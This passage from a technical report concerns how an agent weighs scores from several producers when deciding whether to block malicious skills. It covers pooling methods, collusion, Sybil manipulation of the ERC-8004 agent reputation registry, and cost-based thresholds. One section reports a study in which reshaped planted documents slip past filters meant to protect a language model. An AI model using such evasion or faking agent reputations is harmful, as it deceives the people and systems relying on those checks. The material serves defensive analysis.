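The best choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √(T ln N / 2). With 10 producers and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136 and regret is at most 33.9, or 0.034 per skill. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Neyman proves a similar guarantee for learning the weights of a log-odds pool.

For rare events, though, the bound of 33.9 is too loose to be useful, because a forecaster that gives every skill 2% would have a total expected Brier loss of only 19.6 over 1,000 skills. Under the Brier score with η = 0.5, the weighted mean has a tighter regret bound of ln N / η, which is 4.6 for 10 producers regardless of the number of rounds. Even that is more than the agent could gain, since a producer that gives 14.0% to the skills A scores at 0.80 and 1.3% to all others would beat the constant 2% forecaster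 by only about 0.9.

Log-loss works much better than the Brier loss. With η = 1, each weight is multiplied by the probability the producer gave to what happened, which is Bayes' rule. Regret is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, while the informative producer's advantage over the constant one is about 10.6 in 1,000 skills. If outcomes occur at their expected rates, the informative producer ends with roughly 40,000 times the constant one's weight, compared with 1.5 times under the Brier loss. The agent needs to keep every probability slightly above 0%, because otherwise a single attack that a producer rated at 0% would permanently reduce its weight to zero.

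Hedge is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single producer, not the best combination. It also needs outcomes for blocked skills, which an agent often lacks. A producer with a long good record can keep a high weight for some time after it deteriorates. Wang and colleagues describe weights that discount old errors or count only recent ones. These adapt faster but are noisier when nothing has changed.

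### Accuracy from agreement alone

An agent with no outcomes can still estimate accuracy if several producers have scored the same skills. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. In the simplest case, each producer either flags a skill or passes it. The unknowns are the base rate, each producer's hit rate and each producer's false alarm rate. The method alternates between estimating these rates and estimating which skills are malicious:

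1. Start by giving each skill a probability of malice equal to the share of producers that flagged it.
2. Set the base rate to the mean of these probabilities. Estimate each producer's hit rate by counting every skill as malicious to the extent of its probability, so that a skill at 60% counts as 0.6 of a malicious skill and 0.4 of a benign one. Estimate the false alarm rates in the same way.
3. Recalculate each skill's odds by multiplying the base-rate odds by hit rate / false alarm rate for each producer that flagged it, and by (1 − hit rate)/(1 − false alarm rate) for each that passed it.
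4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If producers use more than two scores, the agent estimates a separate rate for each score instead.

At least three producers are necessary. Two producers' flags give three independent frequencies, too few to determine five unknown rates, while three producers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. The model also assumes that the producers are independent given the truth and that each has the same error rates on every skill. Swapping the malicious and benign labels fits the data equally well, but starting from the vote share identifies the malicious group if most producers are better than chance.

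When producers collude, the independence assumption fails and the method can reward them for it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious. Two honest producers each catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, independently of each other. Three colluding producers all flag the same 500 harmless skills and pass every malicious one. Starting from the vote share, the method settles on these estimates:

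| Producers | True hit rate | True false alarm rate | Estimated hit rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colluders | 0% | 5.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Two honest producers | 80% | 5.0% | 5% | 6.6% |

The method labels the skills on the colluders' list as malicious because that grouping best explains the agreement. A malicious skill that both honest producers flag gets a 0% probability of being malicious. Three scanners that rely on the same faulty feed would have the same effect, even without bad intent.

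A small audit can expose the mistake. Among 20 skills that people have confirmed as malicious, each honest producer would flag about 16 and the colluders would flag none. The agent should compare the estimates with the audit directly, because if it only adds the 20 known labels to the data, the 500 skills on which the colluders agree perfectly could still outweigh those labels.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested how much seed questions, which have known answers, help when most experts are wrong about a subject. They combined three real language models with five synthetic experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The combined answers to economics questions were correct 67.4% of the time with equal weights and 88.9% with weights learned from seed questions in each subject.

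### When equal weights are better

Weights based on a short record can easily favour the wrong producer. If one producer catches 80% of malicious skills and another independently catches 60%, there is a 22% chance that the worse producer catches at least as many in a record containing ten malicious skills. Equal weights avoid that mistake. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

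Weights that also account for correlated errors are even harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues report that weighting forecasters by the inverse of their past squared error, and ignoring the correlations, has generally worked better than estimating the correlations. An agent that ignores correlations should at least group obvious copies first, because two copies of a good producer would each get a high weight.

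Equal weights can work poorly because producers can differ greatly in skill, and those differences can last. To test whether experts' apparent skill was only luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel. Performance varied far more in the real panels than in the scrambled ones, so some experts were consistently better across questions. Learned weights also did much better than equal ones in the earlier ForecastBench test.

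Zheng and Zhang's results suggest that the mix of producers matters most. They weighted language models by exp(average log score on seed questions). They call this Cooke weighting, though it leaves out Cooke's calibration test and information score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Panel | Best single model | Equal weights | One weight per model | Separate weights for each subject |
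|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 87.8 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 88.0 | 83.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

Learned weights gained two points over equal weights among the strong models and four in the mixed panel, but they did not do much better than the best single model in either case. Separate weights for each subject needed more data than one weight per model. With five seed questions per subject, they reached 85.9% in the mixed panel, compared with 86.5% for one weight per model. With fifty, they reached 87.4%, compared with 86.8%.

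### Shrinking a new producer's weight

The agent doesn't have to choose between equal and learned weights. It can start a new producer at a default weight and move towards its record as outcomes arrive:

weight = (n × weight from the record + k × default weight) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of malicious skills in the producer's record, because these are usually rarer than benign ones, and k is the value of n at which the record and the default count equally. Suppose an agent has five producers, the default is 0.2 and k is 20. If a new producer's record contains five malicious skills and suggests a weight of 0.5, the producer gets (5 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2)/25, or 0.26. If the record still suggests 0.5 after 80 malicious skills, the weight rises to 0.44. The agent then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

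Wang and colleagues describe a Bayesian method by Clemen and Winkler that has the same structure and treats prior knowledge about the forecasters' errors as a number of extra observations.

The right k depends on how much producers differ. For an estimated rate, k is roughly the variance of a single outcome divided by the variance of the true rates among producers. If true hit rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, k is 0.24/0.01, or 24. If the standard deviation is 20 points, k is 6. An agent with old records can instead try several values of k and keep the one that would have worked best when its current producers were new.

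The agent can apply the same rule within a producer's record. For example, a scanner's weight for browser skills can start at its overall weight and move away from it as the agent sees more browser skills. Zheng and Zhang's results with five and fifty seed questions suggest this would work better than choosing one level in advance.

### Weight and scale are separate

A producer's scores can be badly scaled and still be highly informative, so the agent should recalibrate them before judging the producer. For example, a producer that gives 80% to the skills A scores at 0.80 and 10% to all others has a Brier score of 0.051, far worse than the 0.0196 of a forecaster that always gives 2%. Recalibration changes the producer's two values to 14.0% and 1.3%, which lowers its Brier score to 0.0187. An agent that set weights from the raw scores would have favoured the constant forecaster. It should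 set weights from the recalibrated scores, using outcomes that it didn't use to fit the recalibration.

Cooke's model doesn't make this correction. Colson and Cooke stress that its "calibration" measures experts' accuracy and doesn't adjust their judgments. An expert who is always wrong in the same direction loses weight, even though a simple correction could make the answers useful. This affects many experts. Calleo found that 75% of 453 experts in 45 published studies had a calibration score below 0.05. An analyst can hardly fit a correction for each expert from ten seed questions, but an agent with thousands of outcomes can.

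Recalibrated producers still need weights in a linear pool, because otherwise producer C would count as much as producer A. They don't need weights in the Bayesian product, because the likelihood ratio already reflects each producer's quality, and a low performance weight would penalise a weak producer twice.

A new producer's likelihood ratio still needs shrinking toward 1, which means no evidence. The agent can raise the estimated ratio to the power n/(n + k), where n is the number of malicious skills used to estimate it and k sets the strength of the shrinkage. With k = 20, a ratio of 8 estimated from five malicious skills becomes 8^0.2, or 1.5, which raises a 2% base rate to 3%. With 80 malicious skills, the same estimate becomes 5.3 and raises the base rate to 9.7%.

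## Reputation built from open feedback

An agent that has no record of its own for a producer can consult reports from others, as it can before hiring or paying another agent. Reputation systems collect these reports and turn them into a score. If anyone can report, the score also reflects reports from those with a reason to manipulate it. The easiest way to manipulate it is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker creates many false identities and the system counts each one as a separate reporter.

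### Counting reports and passing on trust

Beta reputation, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, needs only the number of good reports, g, and the number of bad ones, b:

expected chance of a good outcome = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

The added numbers act as one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. An agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 75%. An agent with 80 good and 20 bad scores 79%, and this estimate is more certain because the standard deviation of the underlying beta distribution falls from 12 percentage points to 4.

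An agent with no reports starts at 50%, which is far too low if 98% of agents are harmless. Adding imaginary reports that match the base rate, 1.96 good and 0.04 bad, raises the starting score to 98%. But these reports carry so little weight that a single complaint, true or false, lowers a newcomer's score to 65%. Fake praise also counts in full, so fifty false good reports would raise the agent with 8 good and 2 bad reports from 75% to 95%.

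EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina developed at Stanford in 2003 for file-sharing networks, weights each report by the standing of whoever made it. Every peer divides its trust among the peers it has had good dealings with, and a few seed peers, which the designers trust from the start, receive some extra:

trust in a peer = (1 − α) × (trust that other peers pass to it) + α × (its share of the seed trust)

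Suppose α is 0.2 and S is the only seed. S divides its trust equally between A and B, who both pass all their trust back to S. X and Y are false identities that vouch only for each other. Solving the equations for all five peers gives the first row of the table. In the second row, B mistakenly passes half of its trust to X.

| | S | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No honest peer vouches for X | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
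| B passes half of its trust to X | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In the first row, the attackers get no trust, however highly they rate each other. In the second, they together hold 31% of all trust, and X outranks the honest peer A. Adding a thousand more false identities would not raise that share, because the group's total depends only on the trust that honest peers pass into it. An honest newcomer also gets zero if nobody connected to the seed has vouched for them. The scores are shares of a fixed total, so they can rank peers but aren't probabilities.

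### What ERC-8004 stores

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep in sync. Its contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports over 550,000 agent identities on such markets by October.

The rules for feedback became looser as the standard developed. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it afterwards. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither rule, and anyone with a blockchain address can rate any agent they don't own or operate. Agents can therefore no longer block ratings from unhappy clients, but people who were never clients can rate them too.

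QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes a contract that stores feedback records. Each record names the agent and the reviewer's address and holds a number, two text tags and an optional link to further evidence. The number can be anything from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, and reviewers make up their own tags. The contract doesn't store an overall reputation. A consumer chooses a set of reviewers and a tag, and the contract returns the mean of the matching records.

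Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registry on three blockchains from its launch to 13 May 2026. They argue that an average of such records can serve as a trust signal only under four conditions:

- Commensurability: the records measure the same quantity on the same scale.
- Robustness: a minority of hostile records can't move the average wherever it likes.
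- Groundedness: each record reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Economic soundness: manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The registry failed all four.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
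| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents have no ratings. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study of Ethereum alone by OB-David, found that about 95% had no client feedback by 9 June. Many of them may not be working agents. Xiong and colleagues collected 173,473 registrations, and only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that declared a service.

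### Stars, yes/no answers and dollars in one field

Reviewers use the number field for very different things.

| Tag | Blockchain | Recorded values | What they seem to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 65 to 95 | Ratings out of 100 |
| health-check | Ethereum | 3 to 4 | Ratings out of 5 |
| review | Ethereum | 3 to 100, median 4 | Ratings out of 5 mixed with ratings out of 100 |
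| reachable | Ethereum | 0 to 65, mostly 1 | Yes/no answers mixed with ratings |
| revenues | Base | 50 to 4,971 | Money earned |
| identity | Base | −10 to 20, mostly −10 | Scores that can be negative |

Suppose an agent has a review of 4 out of 5, another of 90 out of 100, a "yes" for being reachable, and revenue of $1,600. If "yes" counts as 1, the mean is 423.75. Restricting the average to one tag does not fully solve the problem, because reviews can still use different scales. The two reviews alone average 47, although both reviewers were pleased.

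The designers chose this flexibility. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the specification's examples, which include quality out of 100, response time in milliseconds, cumulative revenue and trading yield. It recommends that catalogues convert stars to the 100-point scale, so four stars become 80. But the contract doesn't enforce any conversion, and Xiong and colleagues found no common practice.

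### The price of a better average

Because the contract accepts almost any number, one rating can move an agent's mean to almost any value. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a new rating of (n + 1)t − nm brings the mean to t. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought its mean to zero.

A consumer can stop this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100, but the attacker can then submit several top ratings instead. Let v be the highest rating allowed, and suppose the attacker adds k ratings of v to lift the mean from m to a threshold t:

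1. The new mean is (nm + kv)/(n + k), and it has to be at least t.
2. Multiplying out gives nm + kv ≥ nt + kt.
3. Collecting the terms with k gives k(v − t) ≥ n(t − m).

The number of top ratings needed is therefore:

k = n(t − m)/(v − t), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 75 needs 30 perfect ratings (20 × 15/10) to reach a threshold of 90. At the median costs that Xiong and colleagues measured, 30 ratings cost about $1.65 on Ethereum and 8 cents on Base. But few agents have as many as 20 ratings. The average number is between two and seven, depending on the blockchain. For tags that look like ratings out of 100, the median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

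Lowering a competitor's score takes even fewer ratings. With 20 existing ratings, it takes ten perfect scores to raise a mean from 85 to 90, but only two zeros to lower a mean of 95 to below 90.

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost with the money at stake by looking at payments on Base that they could trace to a single agent. The median agent with such payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. That ratio doesn't measure an attacker's profit, because past payments are not the gain from a higher score. The researchers also didn't measure whether inflated scores had led anyone to lose money. But because a rating costs only a quarter of a cent, even a tiny gain can exceed the cost of faking one.

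### Reviewers without purchases

A record can link to proof of a payment or a task, but hardly any do, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a common payment protocol for agents. Only 6.2% had. This doesn't prove that the others invented their feedback, since some may have used a free service or paid in another way, but a consumer can't tell their feedback apart from invented feedback.

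Few records claimed a proof of payment, and those that did were no more reliable. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for records without any evidence. Nobody checks the claim, so a fake reviewer can fill in the field as easily as a real customer.

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced each reviewer's address back to the address that first sent it money, and flagged reviewers with a common source. One source on BNB Smart Chain had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, 74% of all feedback on that blockchain. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the addresses were never active again.

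Strangers who withdraw funds from the same exchange can share a funding source without colluding, and an attacker can avoid the test by using many sources. The flagged shares could therefore be too high or too low, but behaviour like that of the 80 addresses is hard to explain without collusion.

Removing the flagged feedback mostly erased reputations instead of correcting them. On Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents had no feedback left. Among agents that still had some, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews were concentrated on agents that offered a working service and had raised those agents' median score by 15.9 points.

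### The designers' defence

The ERC-8004 standard makes feedback records public in one format and leaves the scoring to others. Its draft warns that averages over all reviewers are "subject to Sybil/spam attacks", and the deployed contract returns an average only for reviewers the consumer has named. A post in the forum thread *ERC-8004* argues that no single piece of feedback will decide trust, because people will always combine, filter and weight the entries.

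Xiong and colleagues reply that the defences depend on things that don't exist yet. Naming reliable reviewers requires a reputation system for reviewers, and they found none. Choosing a tag doesn't help when reviewers use the same tag with different scales. Outside scoring services start from the same records, which are easy to fake and rarely show that a transaction took place.

The defence holds for a consumer that already knows which reviewers to trust. SATI's guide gives the example of trusting one monitoring service to report whether agents are reachable, and false identities can't affect an average of that service's reports alone. The reply applies to a consumer that doesn't know any reviewers to trust. Such a consumer can have a scoring service filter the feedback, but filtering can't supply the opinions of customers who left no feedback. Pfand8004's *Reputation is a graph property,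 not a number you type* describes an adaptation of EigenTrust to the registry, and 89% of the agents in its index have only one reviewer.

### Two scores from the same records

Scoring services can also reach opposite conclusions from the same records, as the formulas of QuickNode and RNWY show.

QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives each agent a score from 0 to 100. On blockchains without a validation registry, it weights the mean rating at 59%, the number of different reviewers per record at 24%, and the share of feedback that reviewers haven't withdrawn at 18%. It counts only feedback that has certain tags and a value from 0 to 100. If at least 20 ratings are nearly identical, the formula cuts their mean to a quarter.

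RNWY's *One Trust Formula Across EVM and Solana* (2026) starts every agent at 50 and caps the score at 95. Agents gain points if their owner or reviewers have old accounts, and lose points for signs of coordinated reviews. In RNWY's example, an agent gains 10 points because its owner's account is over a year old and 5 because it has never changed hands, and loses 25 for suspicious reviewers. RNWY gives the total as 54, but applying these changes to the starting score of 50 gives 40.

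This example compares two hypothetical agents. The first has 40 ratings, alternating between 90 and 100, from 40 new addresses funded by the same source. Its owner has an old account. The second is an honest newcomer with no feedback.

| | QuickNode (0–100) | RNWY (up to 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with 40 fake ratings | 97 | 40 |
| Honest newcomer | 0 | 55 |

QuickNode's formula gives the fake ratings the maximum score for reviewer diversity because the 40 ratings come from 40 different addresses. Alternating between 90 and 100 also avoids the penalty for identical ratings. QuickNode tells consumers to ignore the score of an agent with fewer than five interactions, but a list sorted by score would still put the newcomer last. RNWY's formula ranks the two agents correctly as long as it detects the common source of money.

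Scores can also match by coincidence. Agent8, on Base, had about 1,200 feedback records by April 2026. RNWY's *Agent8* put their average at 99 out of 100, but then removed them as coordinated and gave the agent 61 based on its ownership alone. QuickNode's *Agent #888*, a later page about the same agent, also gives it 61. That score comes partly from the six records that passed a filter on tags and values; the other 1,194 didn't count. QuickNode still labels its confidence "high". A consumer with both scores might mistake the match for agreement between two sources.

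Neither service fully handles ratings given on different scales. RNWY shows one health check of Agent8 as 4 out of 100, when the reviewer probably meant 4 out of 5. QuickNode counts response times among its ratings. If a reviewer reports them in milliseconds, as the specification's example does, an agent that takes 90 milliseconds to answer gets 90 points, while a faster one that takes 20 gets only 20.

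### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

Some fixes require nothing from newcomers. Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that gives each tag a unit, a range and a direction, with a contract that rejects values outside the range. They also propose limiting how much one reviewer can contribute, because one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, but an attacker can get around that limit by using more addresses.

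Replacing the mean with the median also takes no extra effort, and it makes a single extreme value harmless. It protects less well against many top ratings. If the 20 ratings that average 75 are all below 90, then 21 perfect ratings bring the median to 100, while the mean needed 30 to reach 90. The median is harder to raise than the mean only for agents whose mean was already above 80. The median also hides serious complaints from a minority of customers, so an agent that serves 60% of its customers perfectly and robs the rest has a median of 100.

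Requiring proof of payment would exclude nearly all of the current feedback. New agents would have no reputation until they had paying customers, and agents that work for free would never get one. Attackers could still pay their own agents and get the money back, minus fees. The check could also reject feedback from real customers. Xiong and colleagues suggest verifying that the payment went to the agent's registered address, but of the 669 records on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 pointed to a shared escrow account, which later pays providers at other addresses.

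A stake is a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone shows the review to be false. A post in the *ERC-8004* forum thread suggests one for reports of misconduct, with a period in which others can challenge the report. Someone would have to judge those disputes. To make 30 fake ratings cost more than $100, each deposit would have to exceed $3.33 if challengers catch every fake, or $6.67 if they catch only half. Few honest customers would risk that much to review a service that costs a few cents, and newcomers depend on those customers most.

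Allowing reviewers one vote per funding source forces attackers to find many separate sources, but it also treats honest customers who share a source as one reviewer. Filters based on account age are harder to cheat quickly, although an attacker can prepare accounts in advance. They also penalize a newcomer whose first customers have new accounts.

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026, instead limits how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to other agents. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through intermediaries. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the service. A positive report frees the trust and adds the value of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller. A neutral report only frees the trust,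 and a negative one destroys it.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker's group, each for $10. Honest buyers can then never have more than $20 at risk with that group at one time, even if it contains 10,000 identities that trust each other without limit. The same property kept the attackers' total at 31% in the EigenTrust example, but here the limit is an amount of money. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities, and losses stayed within the limit.

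AgentValve also limits the number of links in a path to keep hostile buyers from destroying trust with false complaints. With at most four links, each dollar an attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust between them.

Newcomers pay for this protection. A new seller can buy its first trust with a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust, so a $5 fee lets it accept $5 of purchases at a time. An attacker who buys trust and steals the same amount gains nothing, but an honest seller also loses the fee, which could be more than it ever earns, given the median of $0.70 on Base. Approving a common payment costs another 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, which is a lot for services that may cost only a few cents.

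The limit works best when buyers notice harm quickly. If a buyer doesn't report before the deadline, AgentValve counts the missing report as neutral and frees the trust, so a seller who cheated can do it again. A skill that starts stealing passwords after three months would pass unnoticed, and positive reports from its early users would have earned the seller more trust by then.

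## Why one threshold for all scorers fails

A global threshold is a single cut-off that an agent applies to scores from every producer. In the running example, the agent averaged the rescaled scores and blocked any skill whose average was above 0.5. It would have used the same threshold whether it could lose very little or everything it had to a malicious skill.

### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

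In the example, blocking a good skill costs 1 and allowing a malicious one costs 20. If a skill has a probability p of being malicious, blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p and allowing it has an expected loss of 20p. Blocking is at least as good as allowing when 1 − p ≤ 20p, which means that p is at least 1/21, or 4.8%. The general rule is:

block if p ≥ cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a wrong approval)

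The right cut-off depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes, so 50% is right only if those costs are equal. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) extends the rule to cases where correct decisions also have costs or benefits, and shows that any reasonable set of costs for two decisions and two outcomes still gives a single cut-off.

A blocking threshold of 4.8% is odds of 1 to 20, and a base rate of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. Blocking is therefore justified if the scores' combined likelihood ratio is at least 49/20, or 2.45.

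The rule requires a calibrated probability. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if an agent knows only one calibrated score for an item, no other way of using that score gives a lower expected loss than the rule. *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that the rule doesn't work with scores that only rank items.

### The decisions for the two skills

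| What the agent compares | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average with 0.5 | 0.62: block | 0.39: allow |
| Linear pool with 4.8% | 7.3%: block | 3.3%: allow |
| Bayesian product with 4.8% | 32.9%: block | 5.8%: block |
| Bayesian product with 4.8%, if B copies A | 14.0%: block | 2.0%: allow |

If the producers' scores are independent given the truth, the agent should block both skills. For skill 2, the expected loss is 0.94 from blocking and 1.15 from allowing. The linear pool allows skill 2 because two uninformative probabilities dilute B's warning.

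Blocking skill 1 is right even if B copies A, as long as a wrong approval is at least 6.1 times as bad as a wrong block. Skill 2 is a closer call. The agent should block it only if a wrong approval is at least 16.3 times as bad, and B's likelihood ratio of 3 could plausibly be as low as 2.4, just under the required 2.45. The 5.8% also assumes that B doesn't copy A, so the agent should check their joint record first.

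### Different scales and opposite directions

Suppose the agent skips the averaging and blocks a skill if any producer's rescaled score is above 0.5. A's score of 0.80 would lead to a block, which is right because it means a 14.0% risk. B's 0.35 would not lead to a block, although it means a 5.8% risk, and C's 0.72 would, although it means only a 2.0% risk. No other cut-off works for all three, because it would have to be below 0.35 to block on B's score and above 0.72 to ignore C's.

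Vulnerability scores have the same problem even when their scales share a maximum. A CVSS score of 7.0 marks a flaw as highly severe. According to Hellsten and colleagues, a 7.0 from Lockheed Martin's IronMiner means attackers are more likely to exploit the flaw than 70% of all known flaws. A cut-off of 7 would therefore select about 30% of known flaws under IronMiner, while more than half of the 600 Microsoft flaws in the 2025 comparison scored 7 or higher under CVSS.

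EPSS scores are probabilities, but a cut-off of 0.5 makes sense for them only if patching a flaw unnecessarily costs as much as being attacked through it. Koscinski and colleagues found that only 19.9% of the flaws that attackers later exploited had ever scored above 0.5, so an organisation that waited for that score would have missed about four in five. More than 22% had no score at all before they were exploited.

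Some scores combine potential damage with signs of trouble. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a composite score of this kind for agents that depend on one another. A cut-off on that score would quarantine agents with powerful permissions even if nothing had gone wrong. The proposed system blocks an agent only if it fails its own test or depends, directly or indirectly, on one that has failed. It uses the composite score only to measure severity.

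Confusing risk scores with trust scores can reverse decisions. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source framework that scores both risk and trust from 0 to 100. It labels a risk score of 85 or more "critical" and a trust score of 75 or more "trusted". If a payment service requires a trust score of at least 60 but receives risk scores by mistake, it will admit an agent with a critical risk score of 90 and reject a low-risk agent with a score of 20. Both scores are within the expected range, so a range check won't catch the mistake.

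### Different base rates

An agent that moves to another marketplace may have to change its decision about a skill even if all the scores stay the same. Skill 1 has a combined likelihood ratio of 24 and skill 2 has one of 3, assuming independent scores. If these ratios also hold in the new marketplace, the decisions are:

| Share of skills that are malicious | Ratio needed for a block | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
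|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 31.2 | 3.7%: allow | 0.5%: allow |
| 0.5% | 9.95 | 10.8%: block | 1.5%: allow |
| 2% | 2.45 | 32.9%: block | 5.8%: block |
| 20% | 0.2 | 85.7%: block | 42.9%: block |

When 20% of skills are malicious, the agent should block any skill unless its scores are at least five times as common among good skills as among malicious ones. The cut-off on the probability that a skill is malicious is 4.8% in every row. The right decision for the same raw scores changes from row to row, so no single cut-off on raw scores can be right in all of them.

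A probability calibrated for the wrong population has a similar effect. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) test filters that keep planted documents away from a language model. They calibrated their own filter on data in which 34% of the documents were planted, then used it where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. If only the share had changed, a document at the filter's 4.8% cut-off would have had an actual risk of about 1% when the share was 9% and about 22% when it was 75%. Correcting each probability for the new base rate fixes this without changing the cut-off.

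### Different costs for each action

The harm from trusting a malicious skill depends on what the agent lets it do. Suppose wrongly blocking a safe skill always causes 1 unit of harm, but trusting a malicious one causes anywhere from 2 to 200.

| Action | Cost if the skill is malicious | Cut-off | Skill 1 (32.9%) | Skill 2 (5.8%) | Unscored skill (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one public file | 2 | 33.3% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
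| Install with normal access | 20 | 4.8% | Block | Block | Allow |
| Send money | 200 | 0.5% | Block | Block | Block |

A single cut-off of 4.8% would stop skill 1 from reading a harmless file and let an unscored skill send money.

The right cut-off can also vary with the amount at stake. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in goodwill, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should refuse a $20 payment if the risk of fraud is at least 34%, and a $1,000 payment if the risk is at least 3.8%. With a single cut-off of 10%, the bank would wrongly refuse a $20 payment with a 15% risk and wrongly approve a $1,000 payment with a 5% risk.

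*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies this idea to agents that rely on stored memories. The agent takes an action only if the expected loss from that action is no higher than the loss from abstaining. The expected loss and the probability of serious harm must also stay below separate limits. The limit on serious harm can stop an action whose expected loss looks acceptable only because serious harm is fairly unlikely.

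### Updates that move the scores

A cut-off can stop working when a producer changes its model. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version of EPSS for 15 June 2026 and called it a 23% improvement. On that day, one flaw's score rose from 0.09% to 0.69% (cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*) and another's fell from 0.52% to 0.23% (cvelogic's *CVE-2025-5813*). An organisation that patched everything above 0.5% would have reversed its decision on both flaws. The new scores may be more accurate, but nobody had tested the old cut-off on them.

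An update can change what even a calibrated probability means. Empirical Security's *EPSS* finds that the same cut-off performs differently across an earlier pair of versions. It suggests the cause is probably a change in the underlying data, especially the addition of malware activity. A model that counts more kinds of attack can give the same flaw a higher probability even if the flaw is no more dangerous.

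When producers announce such changes, some warn about cut-offs more clearly than others. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that policies based on its harm scores may need recalibration as the model improves. Tenable's *Reminder* about its vulnerability ratings told most API users that they didn't need to do anything, because the existing fields would switch to the new model on 1 July 2026. Their software would keep running, but any cut-off in it would apply to the new model's scores.

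The score in a field can also change because a different source supplies it. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) follows a flaw that had a CVSS score of 9.9 a week after publication. Three weeks later, the paper's rule for choosing between sources selected a new score of 8.8 from NVD, which put the flaw below the paper's cut-off of 9.8. The US government listed it as exploited in March 2026.

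Attackers can also shift scores. Kumar and Sahaym found that changing the form of planted documents could make a filter miss nearly all of them at its fixed cut-off, even though it still ranked most of them above clean ones. The filter's AUC would still have been good despite this failure. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such filters and found that 12 didn't report the false alarm rate at the cut-off in use.

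### Items bunched around a cut-off

When many items share the same score, a small change to the cut-off can greatly change how many are selected. Martinuz and Ceravolo ranked 15,141 flaws from early 2026, of which 169 scored above 9.8 and 1,434 scored exactly 9.8. A cut-off of "9.8 or higher" would select 1,603 flaws, over nine times as many as "above 9.8".

The researchers had room for 758 flaws. They chose the last 589 from flaws with tied scores, using an arbitrary rule that took the earliest published first. The resulting list contained four of the 11 flaws that the US government later listed as exploited. Other choices among the tied flaws could have included anywhere from one to five of them.

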